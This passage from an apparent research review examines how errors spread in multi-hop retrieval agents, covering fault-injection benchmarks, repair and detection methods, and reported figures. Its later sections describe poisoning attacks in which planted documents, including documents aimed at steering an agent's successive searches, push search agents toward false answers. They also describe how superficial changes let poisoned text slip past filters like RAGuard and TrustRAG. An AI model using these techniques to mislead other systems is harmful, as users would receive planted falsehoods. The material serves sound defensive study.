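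The instruction did not reliably produce more correct answers. In the first setting, Nemotron gave fewer wrong answers of both kinds, 25 instead of 39, mainly because it abstained more, which is an improvement if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Qwen3-4B almost stopped repeating the earlier error, but its wrong answers rose from 12 to 27 because it gave so many new ones.

The number of correct answers could not rise much, because half the responses used neutral passages that did not contain the answer. With the decisive passages, none of the five models in this small study repeated the earlier answer, even under the standard instruction. The study therefore could not test whether the alternative instruction fixes the failure that lowered Nemotron's score by 16.1 points in the larger experiment, where the earlier answer was confident and the passages were up to 3,000 words long.

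## Injected faults: how often errors reach the answer, and how they are traced and repaired

A wrong final answer rarely shows which step caused it. In the bad Voss run, the first search missed the biography, the sufficiency grader accepted "the Brenning painter" as a birthplace, and the next query was about the wrong station. That query followed reasonably from the grader's verdict, though it looks like the mistake because it names the wrong town. A better first search or a stricter verdict might have prevented the wrong answer. In other runs, an early fault did no harm because a later search supplied the missing fact.

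Someone with only the finished record can't reliably tell these cases apart. Planting the fault avoids this problem because the experimenter then knows where it is.

### Damaging one hop

Pothuru and colleagues used this method to build AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark with seven kinds of fault. It damages hop *h*, then has the same agent generate everything from hop *h* + 1 onwards. Editing a finished record would not be enough, because its later queries would still reflect the undamaged evidence.

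| Fault | What changes at the chosen hop |
|---|---|
| Empty retrieval | The search returns nothing |
| Irrelevant documents | Off-topic documents replace the results |
| Query drift | The system searches with a query that has wandered off the subject |
| False premise | A confident false claim joins the evidence |
| Stale evidence | Outdated information joins the evidence |
| Content corruption | One fact changes in an otherwise relevant document |
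| Early termination | The agent has to answer from the evidence before this hop |

The main experiments used content corruption and four of the others, which Pothuru and colleagues call structural faults: empty, irrelevant, false-premise and stale evidence.

A changed fact is harder to notice than an empty result because the document still suits the query. A program chooses which fact to change. If the evidence contains the correct final answer, the program replaces that. Otherwise it looks for a bridge entity, a name that appears in the evidence and in a later query but not in the question. In the good Voss run, "Halmer" is a bridge entity. If the program finds neither, it changes another prominent name or number. It records the old and new values, so a simple comparison can sort the final answers without a judge model:

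- **Resisted.** The answer is correct.
- **Absorbed.** The answer is wrong and contains the false value.
- **Derailed.** The answer is wrong in some other way.

### How often the agents recovered

The table gives the share of damaged runs that still ended with a correct answer.

| Fault | Agent and questions | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Claude Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 82% of 240 | 84% of 224 | 82% of 120 |
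| Structural | Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 96% of 248 | 98% of 128 | – |
| Changed fact | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, both datasets | 71% of 311 | 70% of 168 | 27% of 48 |

Multiplying the accuracies of the steps would count all these runs as failures. The near-total recovery on HotpotQA also fits the earlier point that many of its questions can be answered without one of the hops. Changed facts did more damage than structural faults, perhaps because an empty or off-topic result prompts the agent to search again and a changed fact does not. The two experiments also used different retrievers and partly different agents, which may account for some of the difference.

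The drop in recovery to 27% at hop 3 suggests that late errors are harder to repair, but a difference in datasets may also explain it. The hop 3 runs all come from MuSiQue, while the figures for hops 1 and 2 include the easier HotpotQA. MuSiQue contributed 31 failures at hop 1, 28 at hop 2 and 35 at hop 3, so its recovery rate may have been low throughout. The structural faults, which the researchers tested on MuSiQue at all three hops, show no drop. If late errors are harder to repair, one likely reason is that the agent has fewer searches left to find the true fact. In 226 of the 527 runs with a changed fact, it wrote no further query.

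#### Most wrong answers did not repeat the false fact

| Hop with the changed fact | Resisted | Absorbed | Derailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 32 | 59 |
| 2 | 117 | 20 | 31 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 27 |

Of the 177 wrong answers, 117 did not contain the false value. Agents absorbed the false value in 15% of cases when it replaced the final answer, in 7% when it replaced a bridge entity, and in none of the 74 cases when it replaced something else. Only 19 of the 301 runs with at least one later query included the false value in a query. A monitor that searched the later steps for a known false fact would therefore miss most of the damage.

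The earlier example from Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as derailed. The program replaced the bridge entity "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second hop. The agent never searched for the false name, but it still failed to find the president.

"Chris Harrison" is an odd replacement for a country, so an agent has little reason to use the name when searching for the country's president. A plausible error, such as the wrong town for Voss's birthplace, would probably enter later queries more often. The rate of 19 in 301 may therefore understate how often natural errors redirect a search.

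#### What could inflate or depress these rates

Pothuru and colleagues damaged only the copy of the evidence inside the run and left the document collection clean, so an agent that searched again could find the true fact. An error in the collection would come back with each new search. The structural experiment also started only from runs that had ended correctly, which favours easier questions.

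Comparisons between hops are uncertain because the questions differ. On MuSiQue, the structural failures at hops 1, 2 and 3 came from 22, 18 and 10 questions, with little overlap between the groups.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the agent resumes from the same hop without a fault. The models ran at their default sampling temperature, so some undamaged runs would have ended differently the second time. The harm from the fault is

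Pr[ correct | resumed without a fault ] − Pr[ correct | do(*f*, *h*) ].

If 5% of undamaged runs failed when resumed, a failure rate of 18% among damaged runs would mean the fault had added 13 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where 2% to 4% of damaged runs failed, ordinary variation could explain all the failures.

### Tracing a failure to its hop

Because the experimenters know which hop they damaged, they can test whether a diagnostic method finds it. Exact-hop accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method names the damaged hop. Pothuru and colleagues compared four methods:

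- **Coverage rule.** It looks for the words of the correct answer in the evidence at each hop and blames the earliest hop with too few of them.
- **Model judge.** A language model reads the record and names the earliest hop that went wrong.
- **Frozen-hop repair.** The system repeats the search at one hop on clean documents, leaves every other hop as it was, and forces an answer. It blames the earliest hop whose repair makes the answer correct.
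- **Suffix regeneration.** The system repairs a hop in the same way but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

All four use the correct answer, so none could diagnose a live question whose answer nobody knows yet.

| Method | Structural: hop 1 (43 failures) | Hop 2 (36) | Hop 3 (21) | Changed fact: hop 1 (91) | Hop 2 (51) | Hop 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
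| Model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Suffix regeneration | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Always "hop 1" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage rule's score of 0.91 at hop 1 is weak evidence that it can locate faults, because it picked hop 1 in 96 of the 100 structural failures, wherever the fault was. A rule that always picked hop 1 would have scored 1.00 there. The first hop of a multi-hop question usually finds an intermediate fact, so its evidence rarely contains the final answer, and the rule nearly always marks it as insufficient.

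That constant answer is also a baseline for the other methods. Over all 100 structural failures, it would have been right 43 times, compared with 41 for frozen-hop repair, 39 for the coverage rule and 29 for the judge. For changed facts at hops 1 and 2, it would have been right on 91 of 142 failures, the same as suffix regeneration. The judge was right on 64, and only frozen-hop repair did better than the constant answer, with 110.

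The judge has some ability to locate a changed fact. It named hop 2 in 49% of failures when the fault was at hop 2, compared with 20% when it was at hop 1 and 3% when it was at hop 3. With structural faults, it named hop 3 in a third of cases even when the fault was at hop 1 or 2, and this tendency accounts for much of its 0.43 score at hop 3.

In the East Timor run, hop 2 was damaged. Only frozen-hop repair identified it correctly. The coverage rule and suffix regeneration traced the error to hop 1, and the judge traced it to hop 3. Suffix regeneration probably failed because it tests hop 1 first. After repeating that search, the agent also redoes hop 2, finds the undamaged page about East Timor and reaches the right answer, so the method traces the error to hop 1. This would also explain the method's score of 0.14 at hop 2.

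Frozen-hop repair can fail in the opposite way, because it keeps the results of later queries. If an early error led the agent to write bad queries later, the answer may stay wrong even after the early hop is repaired. At hop 2, frozen-hop repair was correct on 30 of 51 changed facts and the judge on 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Frozen-hop repair also used more tokens per correct diagnosis (5,750 against 3,960).

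### Redoing part of a failed run

To repair a run, a system doesn't need to find the original fault as long as it changes something that restores the right answer. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, present a system that keeps the sound part of a failed run and redoes the rest:

1. A model judges whether the retrieved documents are sufficient.
2. It names the type of error and the earliest faulty action, without seeing the correct answer.
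3. The system keeps everything before that action.
4. It applies a repair that suits the error. It may reformat the answer, reason again over the same documents, rewrite the queries and fetch more results, or write a new plan.

The coverage rule in AgenticRAG-FP loosely adapts this diagnosis from Doctor-RAG. It matches words from the correct answer instead of judging sufficiency, so its zeros are not evidence against Doctor-RAG.

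The table shows how many points each repair method added to the exact-match score of a ReAct agent built on Qwen3-8B. The sample for each dataset appears to be 500 questions.

| Repair method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from scratch | +17.4 | +11.6 | +6.0 | 8,113 |
| Check each step and retry | +12.4 | +9.4 | +3.6 | 9,927 |
| RAG-Critic | +18.0 | +13.4 | +8.6 | 15,610 |
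| Doctor-RAG | +25.8 | +19.6 | +10.0 | 5,261 |

Doctor-RAG gained the most and used 35% fewer tokens than a rerun, but its advantage depends on the agent. With Search-R1 on HotpotQA, it added 12.4 points, compared with 12.2 for a rerun.

All the methods in the table were applied only to runs already known to be wrong from the reference answer, so their harm rate was zero by design. A deployed system would have to choose which runs to repair and would sometimes make a correct answer wrong. If half of a system's answers were correct and it tried to repair every run, Doctor-RAG's repair rate of 26.1% would add 13 percentage points to accuracy, but a harm rate of 10% would subtract five.

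Reruns from scratch corrected 15.7% of the wrong answers without any diagnosis. This suggests how much answers can vary between attempts, at least for a model of this size. AgenticRAG-FP did not control for this variation.

Doctor-RAG's diagnosis agreed with human annotators about 60% of the time, but when Jiao and colleagues supplied the true error type and location, the gain for ReAct on HotpotQA rose only from 25.8 to 27.8 points. Missing evidence seems to be a bigger obstacle than misdiagnosis. For each of the three agents on MuSiQue, Doctor-RAG repaired only about 9% of runs in which poor reasoning had led the agent to miss evidence. On HotpotQA, it repaired 22% to 61% of reasoning errors when the agent already had enough evidence.

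If the system cuts too early, it wastes tokens repeating sound steps, and if it cuts too late, it keeps the error. In the bad Voss run, if the system diagnosed the query about Brenning station as the error, it would keep the conclusion that Voss was born in Brenning and start the repaired run from it.

### Answering again from the evidence alone

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, describe an agent (EIR) that limits the effect of errors without having to locate them. As the agent reads, it keeps one list of what it still needs to know and another of what it has concluded. A program separately stores the exact text of every paragraph the agent opens. When reading ends, a fresh call to the same model receives only the question and the stored text, without the agent's lists, reasoning or provisional answer. A wrong conclusion can therefore affect the final answer only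 by changing what the agent reads.

One question was to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identified Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. Reflexion, a method that retries a failed question with written feedback, had both facts in its context but answered "Eleanor" in all five attempts. In a separate demonstration run, EIR's agent also reached a wrong provisional answer, but the fresh call answered "Mary".

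The main test used 1,000 questions per dataset and supplied 10 or 20 paragraphs with each question. The table gives F1 scores. "Direct" is an ordinary agent that reads the paragraphs and submits its own answer. Reflexion had up to five attempts and stopped when an answer matched the reference, a check that no deployed system would have.

| Model and dataset | Direct | Reflexion | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|
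| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.37 | 67.66 | 72.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.69 | 65.95 | 70.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.82 | 50.86 | 51.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.19 | 65.13 | 74.05 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.10 | 58.97 | 74.89 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.42 | 42.80 | 57.54 |

EIR averaged 4.85 model calls per question, compared with 3.24 for Direct and 12.41 for Reflexion. It scored 10.6 to 29.1 points higher than a method that checks every action before taking it. That method needed 35.29 calls.

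Part of EIR's lead over Direct comes from Direct's unreadable outputs and has little to do with discarding bad reasoning. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scoring program could not read up to 20% of Direct's outputs. Excluding the affected questions cut EIR's lead on MuSiQue from 11.2 to 3.8 points. A single call that read all the supplied paragraphs, without an agent, averaged 65.6 across the six settings, close to EIR's 66.9, but a system that has to search millions of pages can't read everything in one call.

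A test on HotpotQA, with search over 5.23 million Wikipedia introductions, better isolates the effect of the fresh final call. Diehl and Lim compared the answer that EIR's agent submitted with the answer from the fresh call in the same run. In 909 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, F1 rose from 43.6 for the submitted answers to 64.8 for the fresh call's answers, which gained 254 exact matches and lost 33. In 409 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 rose from 55.0 to 61.9, with 55 exact matches gained and 20 lost. Part of the gain may come from shorter answers, since F1 and exact match both penalise extra words.

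The fresh call can't use a fact that the agent never read. In the bad Voss run, it would receive the museum page and the page on Brenning station but not the biography. It might detect that information is missing, but it could not find Halmer.

In the main test, 1,248 of EIR's 2,758 answers that were not exact matches came from runs that had missed at least one supporting paragraph. When Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 335 of these became exact matches, compared with 17 when they repeated the call on the old evidence. They also let the model request up to two more paragraphs on any question, without telling it which answers were wrong. This corrected 211 answers but made 83 correct ones wrong, and it needed 37% more calls.

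Repairing the agent's notes during the run worked less well than ignoring them at the end. One version of EIR tracked which conclusions depended on which and revised the dependent ones when a claim changed. It scored three to five F1 points lower than ordinary EIR on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The score was about as low when the system worked out the revisions but did not apply them, so bad revisions can't be the main cause of the loss.

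### Supervising the plan

*STRIDE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent errors from spreading by planning the structure of the reasoning before the first search. For example, when asked who wrote the book that the film *Lincoln* was based on, an agent that starts from the name may search for Abraham Lincoln and end up with one of his biographers. STRIDE's planner first writes the chain without names, from film to source book to author, and then turns it into specific sub-questions.

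A second component, the Supervisor, tracks which sub-questions have answers, which are still open and which queries have failed. At each step it calls for a search, a rewritten query or an answer from known facts. It can run independent sub-questions in parallel and delays any that depend on an answer it doesn't have yet.

The comparison system, DualRAG, also alternates between reasoning and searching. The table gives exact match on 1,000 questions per dataset.

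| Model and system | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DualRAG | 66.0% | 57.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, STRIDE | 66.1% | 56.4% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, DualRAG | 62.2% | 55.2% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, STRIDE | 69.2% | 54.9% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, STRIDE without the Supervisor | 44.8% | 52.2% | 18.3% |

STRIDE was clearly ahead on MuSiQue, whose questions need the most hops, and slightly behind on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning its components on its own successful runs raised the Qwen3-8B scores further, to 73.8%, 60.1% and 35.0%. Replacing the Supervisor with a fixed sequence of steps lowered the score by 10.5 points on MuSiQue and 24.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the fixed sequence also bases each search only on the previous answer, so the drop doesn't measure how many errors the Supervisor repairs.

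The Supervisor does not detect false acceptances, because it records a search as a failure only when the component that extracts facts finds none. In the Voss example, that component could accept "the Brenning painter" as a fact about where she came from. The Supervisor would then mark the birthplace as solved and never trigger a rewrite.

Chen and colleagues report that rewrites succeeded on 40.3% of the questions that triggered them, or 58.7% after fine-tuning. They counted a rewrite as successful if the final answer shared at least one word with the reference answer, and they did not run the same questions without the rewrite.

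The error analysis of STRIDE on MuSiQue assigns each failed run to a single type of error. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first checks the plan. If the plan is sound, the analysis checks whether the system found the gold documents, and it counts any remaining failure as an execution error. This gives 234 planning errors, 290 retrieval errors and 118 execution errors. A run with both a bad plan and a missing document counts only as a planning error, even if a better plan would not have saved it. The counts therefore don't always show which error caused a failure, which is the problem fault injection was meant to solve.

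### Training from the last step backwards

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering Through Backtracking Correction*, train a model to make fewer errors. The model receives five documents from a single search, judges the relevance of each in turn with a short explanation, and then answers. An early misjudgement can spread because it is part of the model's input when it judges the later documents.

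In one example, the question is who wrote *Fruits*. The documents include a page on the author of the manga *Fruits Basket*, a page on the author of *The Fruits of America*, and a page on Valerie Bloom's picture book *Fruits*. A model trained on complete chains of reasoning accepted the manga page, then the other two, and gave the manga's author as its answer. The model trained with Backtracking Correction rejected the first two pages and answered "Valerie Bloom".

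After a short warm-up, the training works as follows:

1. The model receives correct judgements of the first four documents, judges the fifth and answers.
2. The trainers collect its mistakes and have the model correct them with the help of the true relevance labels.
3. Training makes the corrected continuation more likely than the mistaken one.
4. The process moves back one document at a time, until the model judges all five itself.

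Each round therefore adds one new decision to those that the model has already practised. For a correct beginning *s*, a corrected continuation *y*⁺ and a mistaken one *y*⁻, the loss is

−log σ( *β* log [π(*y*⁺|*s*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*s*)] − *β* log [π(*y*⁻|*s*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*s*)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the mistake to the correction.

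With Llama 2 7B, Backtracking Correction scored 58.4% on PopQA, 68.1% on TriviaQA, 47.6% on Web Questions and 44.5% on SQuAD. Training on complete chains from the same data gave 55.4%, 64.7%, 43.4% and 42.3%. Feng and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Backtracking Correction differs both in training backward and in having the model learn from its own mistakes, so the gain of two to four points can't be attributed to the backward order alone. Training curves on PopQA suggest that the backward order makes learning steadier.

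Because each training example begins with correct judgements, the model practises avoiding the next mistake but not recovering from an earlier one. The method also has no search loop, so these results don't show whether it would keep a wrong fact out of a later query.

### How CHARM's cascades were made

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, reports far larger effects from watching a run as it happens. The system, CHARM, gives each stage of a run three scores between 0 and 1. The first rises when a stage's output does not follow from the evidence retrieved at the start, the second when the meaning shifts between stages, and the third when the model's confidence grows unexpectedly. CHARM raises an alarm if

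0.4 × unsupported output + 0.4 × shift in meaning + 0.2 × rise in confidence ≥ 0.55.

When CHARM detects an error, it searches again, asks a second model to check the claim, or returns to an earlier stage. Mishra reports that, on runs by GPT-4o, CHARM detected 89.4% of cascading errors, raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs, and reduced error propagation by 82.1%.

Mishra created the cascades artificially. In 500 HotpotQA runs, Mishra replaced the top search result with a false version written by GPT-4o. In 400 MuSiQue runs, Mishra added a misleading hint to the context at the second stage, and in 400 2WikiMultiHopQA runs, added passages like those an attacker might plant to the document collection. A custom set of 200 runs used all three methods and a fourth, which deleted words such as "possibly" to make a doubtful statement look certain.

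Runs were labeled "cascades" if an error had been injected, regardless of its effect on the answer. The label therefore includes runs in which the agent would have recovered unaided, which may be common given the recovery rates in AgenticRAG-FP. For the custom set, reviewers also confirmed that each injection had produced a "detectable cascade", which makes the 91.2% detection rate on that set hard to interpret.

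The HotpotQA faults also suit CHARM's detection method. CHARM compares later stages with both the top search result and a summary of the top three. The injection changed only the top result, so the other two could reveal the fault. In the Voss example, the error is a misreading of a correct museum page, and the first set of results might not contradict that misreading.

Mishra counted a detection only if the alarm came no more than one stage after the fault. Under a looser rule that counted any alarm before the final stage, CHARM caught all 1,500 cascades. This perfect score suggests that the faults were easier to spot than natural errors, and Mishra acknowledges that they are "semantically distinguishable by design". The one-stage limit also makes the comparison with other detectors doubtful. SelfCheckGPT examines only the final output at stage five, so it could not have caught a first-stage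 fault in time. It still has a score of 26.1% on HotpotQA, so Mishra must have scored it by a different rule.

The 82.1% figure compares the rates of wrong final answers on the damaged runs:

reduction = 1 − (error rate with CHARM / error rate without it).

If 60% of the damaged runs would have ended wrong without CHARM, it would reduce that share to about 11%; if 20% would have, it would reduce it to about 4%. This benefit includes the effect of the extra searches and checks that follow an alarm. When the fault exists only in one run's context, any new search of the clean collection may remove it. A fairer control would search again at the same stage whether or not there was an alarm, as Wu and colleagues did with Reflective RAG.

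The false alarm rate matters more when cascades are rare. Suppose 100 runs in 1,000 contain a cascade. CHARM would catch about 89 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so roughly a third of its alarms would be false. When Mishra added three similar but false documents to each run in the custom set, the detection rate fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and the false alarm rate rose to 7.8%.

In a small pilot, CHARM raised an alarm on 38 of 50 HotpotQA runs that had failed without any injected fault, and 34 of the 38 were classed as cascades on manual inspection. In the 12 runs without an alarm, the error first appeared when the model wrote its final answer. The pilot included no successful runs and did not test whether acting on the alarms would have corrected the answers.

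## Planted documents

In the fault-injection experiments, the false fact existed only in one run's copy of the evidence, so an agent that searched again could still find the true one. Someone who can add text to the searched collection can remove that safeguard. Many systems search sources that other people can edit, such as Wikipedia, shared company files or the open web. Researchers call it poisoning when someone edits such a source to make the system give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the planted answer.

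A single retrieval offers little protection against planted documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven such attacks on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini answering from five retrieved passages. The attacks succeeded on 51% to 97% of the questions. A self-reflective pipeline might do better by checking the evidence and by searching again.

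### Instructions to check the evidence

In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of checking without a second search by changing only the instructions to the answering model. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG, an attack that many later studies use as a baseline, succeeded on Natural Questions.

| Model | Told to answer briefly | Told to check the passages | Told to check and to use its own knowledge |
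|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81% | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen-Max | 89% | 39% | 27% |

Across five attacks and these three models, the average attack success rate fell from 77% with the first instruction to 27% with the last. The instructions to check also left out the request for a brief answer, which may explain part of the drop. The method also depends on what the model already knows. Natural Questions covers facts that large models have often seen in training. A model that has never read about Edda Voss could not use its own knowledge to reject a false page about her.

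### One search compared with several

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested systems on 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, all using the same model, GPT-5 mini. One system retrieved ten passages and answered. The other was an agent that could search as often as it liked and reopen individual documents. Both answered about 92% of questions correctly on the clean collection. Korn then added one false document per question, either a plain false passage or one that an attacker had crafted to mislead. The table counts only questions that each system had answered correctly without the planted document.

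| Planted document | Success against single retrieval | Success against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain false passage | 30.7% | 9.4% |
| Plain false passage, where the first search returned it | 49.3% | 14.9% |
| Crafted document | 81.9% | 43.8% |

The agent resisted both kinds better, and the second row shows that it didn't just avoid the false passage by luck. The added time was fairly small, with a median of 11.0 seconds against 6.4. But the crafted document still misled the agent on more than four questions in ten. Korn also looked only at questions where the agent's first search had returned the planted document in both tests. Most of the crafted document's advantage over the plain one remained, so the agent was less likely to reject the crafted text once it had retrieved it.

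The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from searching again, because the two systems also differed in their instructions and tools, and Korn did not vary the number of searches. Every question had a correct passage among the first ten results on the clean collection, which made it easier for the agent to notice a conflict. The first results for a multi-hop question may not include such a passage.

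The agent repeated characteristic wording from the crafted document in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% of those from single retrieval. Korn suggests that the loop gives the model more chances to absorb misleading language. A simpler explanation is that the agent describes its search as it answers, so it has more opportunities to repeat what it read.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with shopping advice in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They planted pages that promoted invented brands among 72,039 real web pages, then asked Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B for recommendations. In one version, the model searched once, received the full text of the top pages and had to answer. In the other, it could keep searching and choose which pages to open. Both models recommended the invented brands less often when they could keep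 searching, with or without a warning about unreliable pages. The difference remained when both versions had encountered the planted pages.

With repeated searching and no warning, Kimi-K3 still recommended an invented brand in 38.1% of the runs that encountered one, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 34.2%. Repeated searching did not clearly improve the models' ability to explain why the evidence was unreliable, and in most conditions their answers were no more useful, or slightly less useful.

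A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of accuracy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, found that PoisonedRAG produced the planted answer in only 0% to 10% of cases across four search agents and three multi-hop datasets, yet exact match fell by 7 to 24 points. The planted answer was a harmful response, which was probably easier to reject than the plausible wrong answers in Korn's experiment.

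Zhang and colleagues found that planted documents made for single-retrieval systems also worked against many designs that are more complex, including some that search repeatedly. FLARE held up well mainly because it often skips the search when the model is confident, and in those cases it doesn't read the planted text.

### When every search can return the falsehood

A planted document, unlike a one-time fault, can turn up in every new search, even when the agent rewords its query. A stopping rule that ends the search when an answer repeats, such as TASR's, could then end it because the system read the same document twice.

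The loop's graders may not catch a planted document, since it can match the names in the question and contain enough information to support a false answer. To reject it, the system needs evidence from another source and must detect the conflict.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents do this. An agent can answer each of its 100 questions by combining several records, and two separate sets of records lead to each correct answer. The researchers then add one document that states a wrong answer outright and leave all the true records in place. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

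The true records could still be found. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, every run with the false document retrieved both that document and at least one true record. But the false document caused the agent to stop searching too early. It searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records on 16 questions instead of 45.

A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows why a larger search limit would not fix this. Suppose the agent has read the false claim and needs *m* more searches to disprove it. Before each one, it stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. Then

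Pr[ false answer ] = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

If *s* is 20% and the agent needs three searches to find the disproof, it gives the false answer 49% of the time, even if it always answers correctly after finding it. Allowing 100 searches doesn't lower that rate, because the failed runs end before the agent finds the disproof.

GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 questions correctly when the researchers gave it all the task's records along with the false document and no search tool. In the matching run with search, it answered 12 correctly. This shows that the model could usually resolve the conflict once it had read everything relevant, although in a few runs the agent gave the false answer even after retrieving records that disproved it. The result does not mean that a single retrieval would beat the loop, because no ordinary search returns exactly the right records.

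The benchmark is a severe test because the false answer is easy to find and the true one is scattered. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% when the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly.

Systems that write long research reports have a similar weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Deep Research and two open-source frameworks, each with three models, by adding one misleading document per task to the material they could access. On average, 54.7% of the reports adopted the document's false conclusion, while none did without it. Moving the document down the search results hardly changed the rate in the open-source systems, and planting more documents did not consistently raise it.

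### Steering the next search

Repeated searching also has a weakness that a single retrieval does not. Each query depends on earlier results, so a planted document can influence what the agent looks for next. Choi and colleagues tested documents aimed at successive steps of a run, to draw the agent away from the user's question and towards a planted answer. The attacker could publish documents but had no access to the model or the retriever. The table shows success rates for PoisonedRAG, then for the attack on successive steps.

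| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 8% → 39% | 10% → 66% | 2% → 54% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 8% → 64% | 4% → 78% | 0% → 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4% → 51% | 5% → 57% | 2% → 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9% → 23% | 7% → 53% | 2% → 39% |

The attack worked best on MuSiQue for every agent. Its questions need the most hops, which may give the attacker more searches to influence, but the agents were also least accurate on MuSiQue before any attack.

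The study did not include a single-retrieval system, so these rates cannot show that a loop is more vulnerable overall. They do show that a loop's resistance to isolated false documents does not extend to documents aimed at the loop itself. These attacks deliberately cause the query drift that happened by accident in the Voss example.

### Defences and their costs

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences, all added to single retrieval. The table gives results on Natural Questions for six of them. CorruptRAG-AK is the crafted attack that Korn also used.

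| Defence | Method | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG-AK success | Correct answers under CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds unusual | 60% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages lead to its answer | 57% | 62% | 37% |
| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 69% | 23% |
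| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately and combines the results | 31% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | Filters the passages and then checks what remains | 5% | 4% | 70% |

RobustRAG and TrustRAG did best, but they seem to lower accuracy when there is nothing to defend against. One attack in the benchmark, Phantom, failed completely against the undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. On the same questions, accuracy was 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG.

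When Zhang and colleagues added many more correct passages to the collection, CorruptRAG-AK's success rate also fell, from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. This may partly explain why repeated searching helps, since an agent that searches more can read more correct passages. Repeated searching would help less on obscure subjects, where few correct passages exist.

Comparing sources is the obvious remedy for a lone false document, but the versions tested so far need a lot of computation. Korn tried a debate in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and argued about the answer. The crafted document succeeded on 45.5% of the questions the system could otherwise answer, about the same as for the search agent. Even on the clean collection, the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. Korn's version differed from the original design, which may have weakened it. Another system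 examined about 2,600 passages per question by breaking them into parts. It cut the attack's success rate to 24.4% but took a median of 79.5 seconds.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) measured how often such defences remove clean documents. A method that looks for contradictions between passages wrongly removed 42.0% of clean documents and took 7.3 seconds per question on a desktop processor. If each gold passage faced that risk independently, a question that needed three would lose at least one about 80% of the time. TrustRAG's first filter removed 24.4% of clean documents. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 did not report this error rate at their recommended setting.

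Some filters also seem to detect superficial features left by the way researchers built the test documents. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's documents and left the false claims unchanged, the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The search still returned 93% of the altered documents. A different superficial change to medical documents raised the share that TrustRAG's first filter missed from 0% to 82.7%. TrustRAG's 4% in the table above may therefore be too optimistic for an attacker who adapts.

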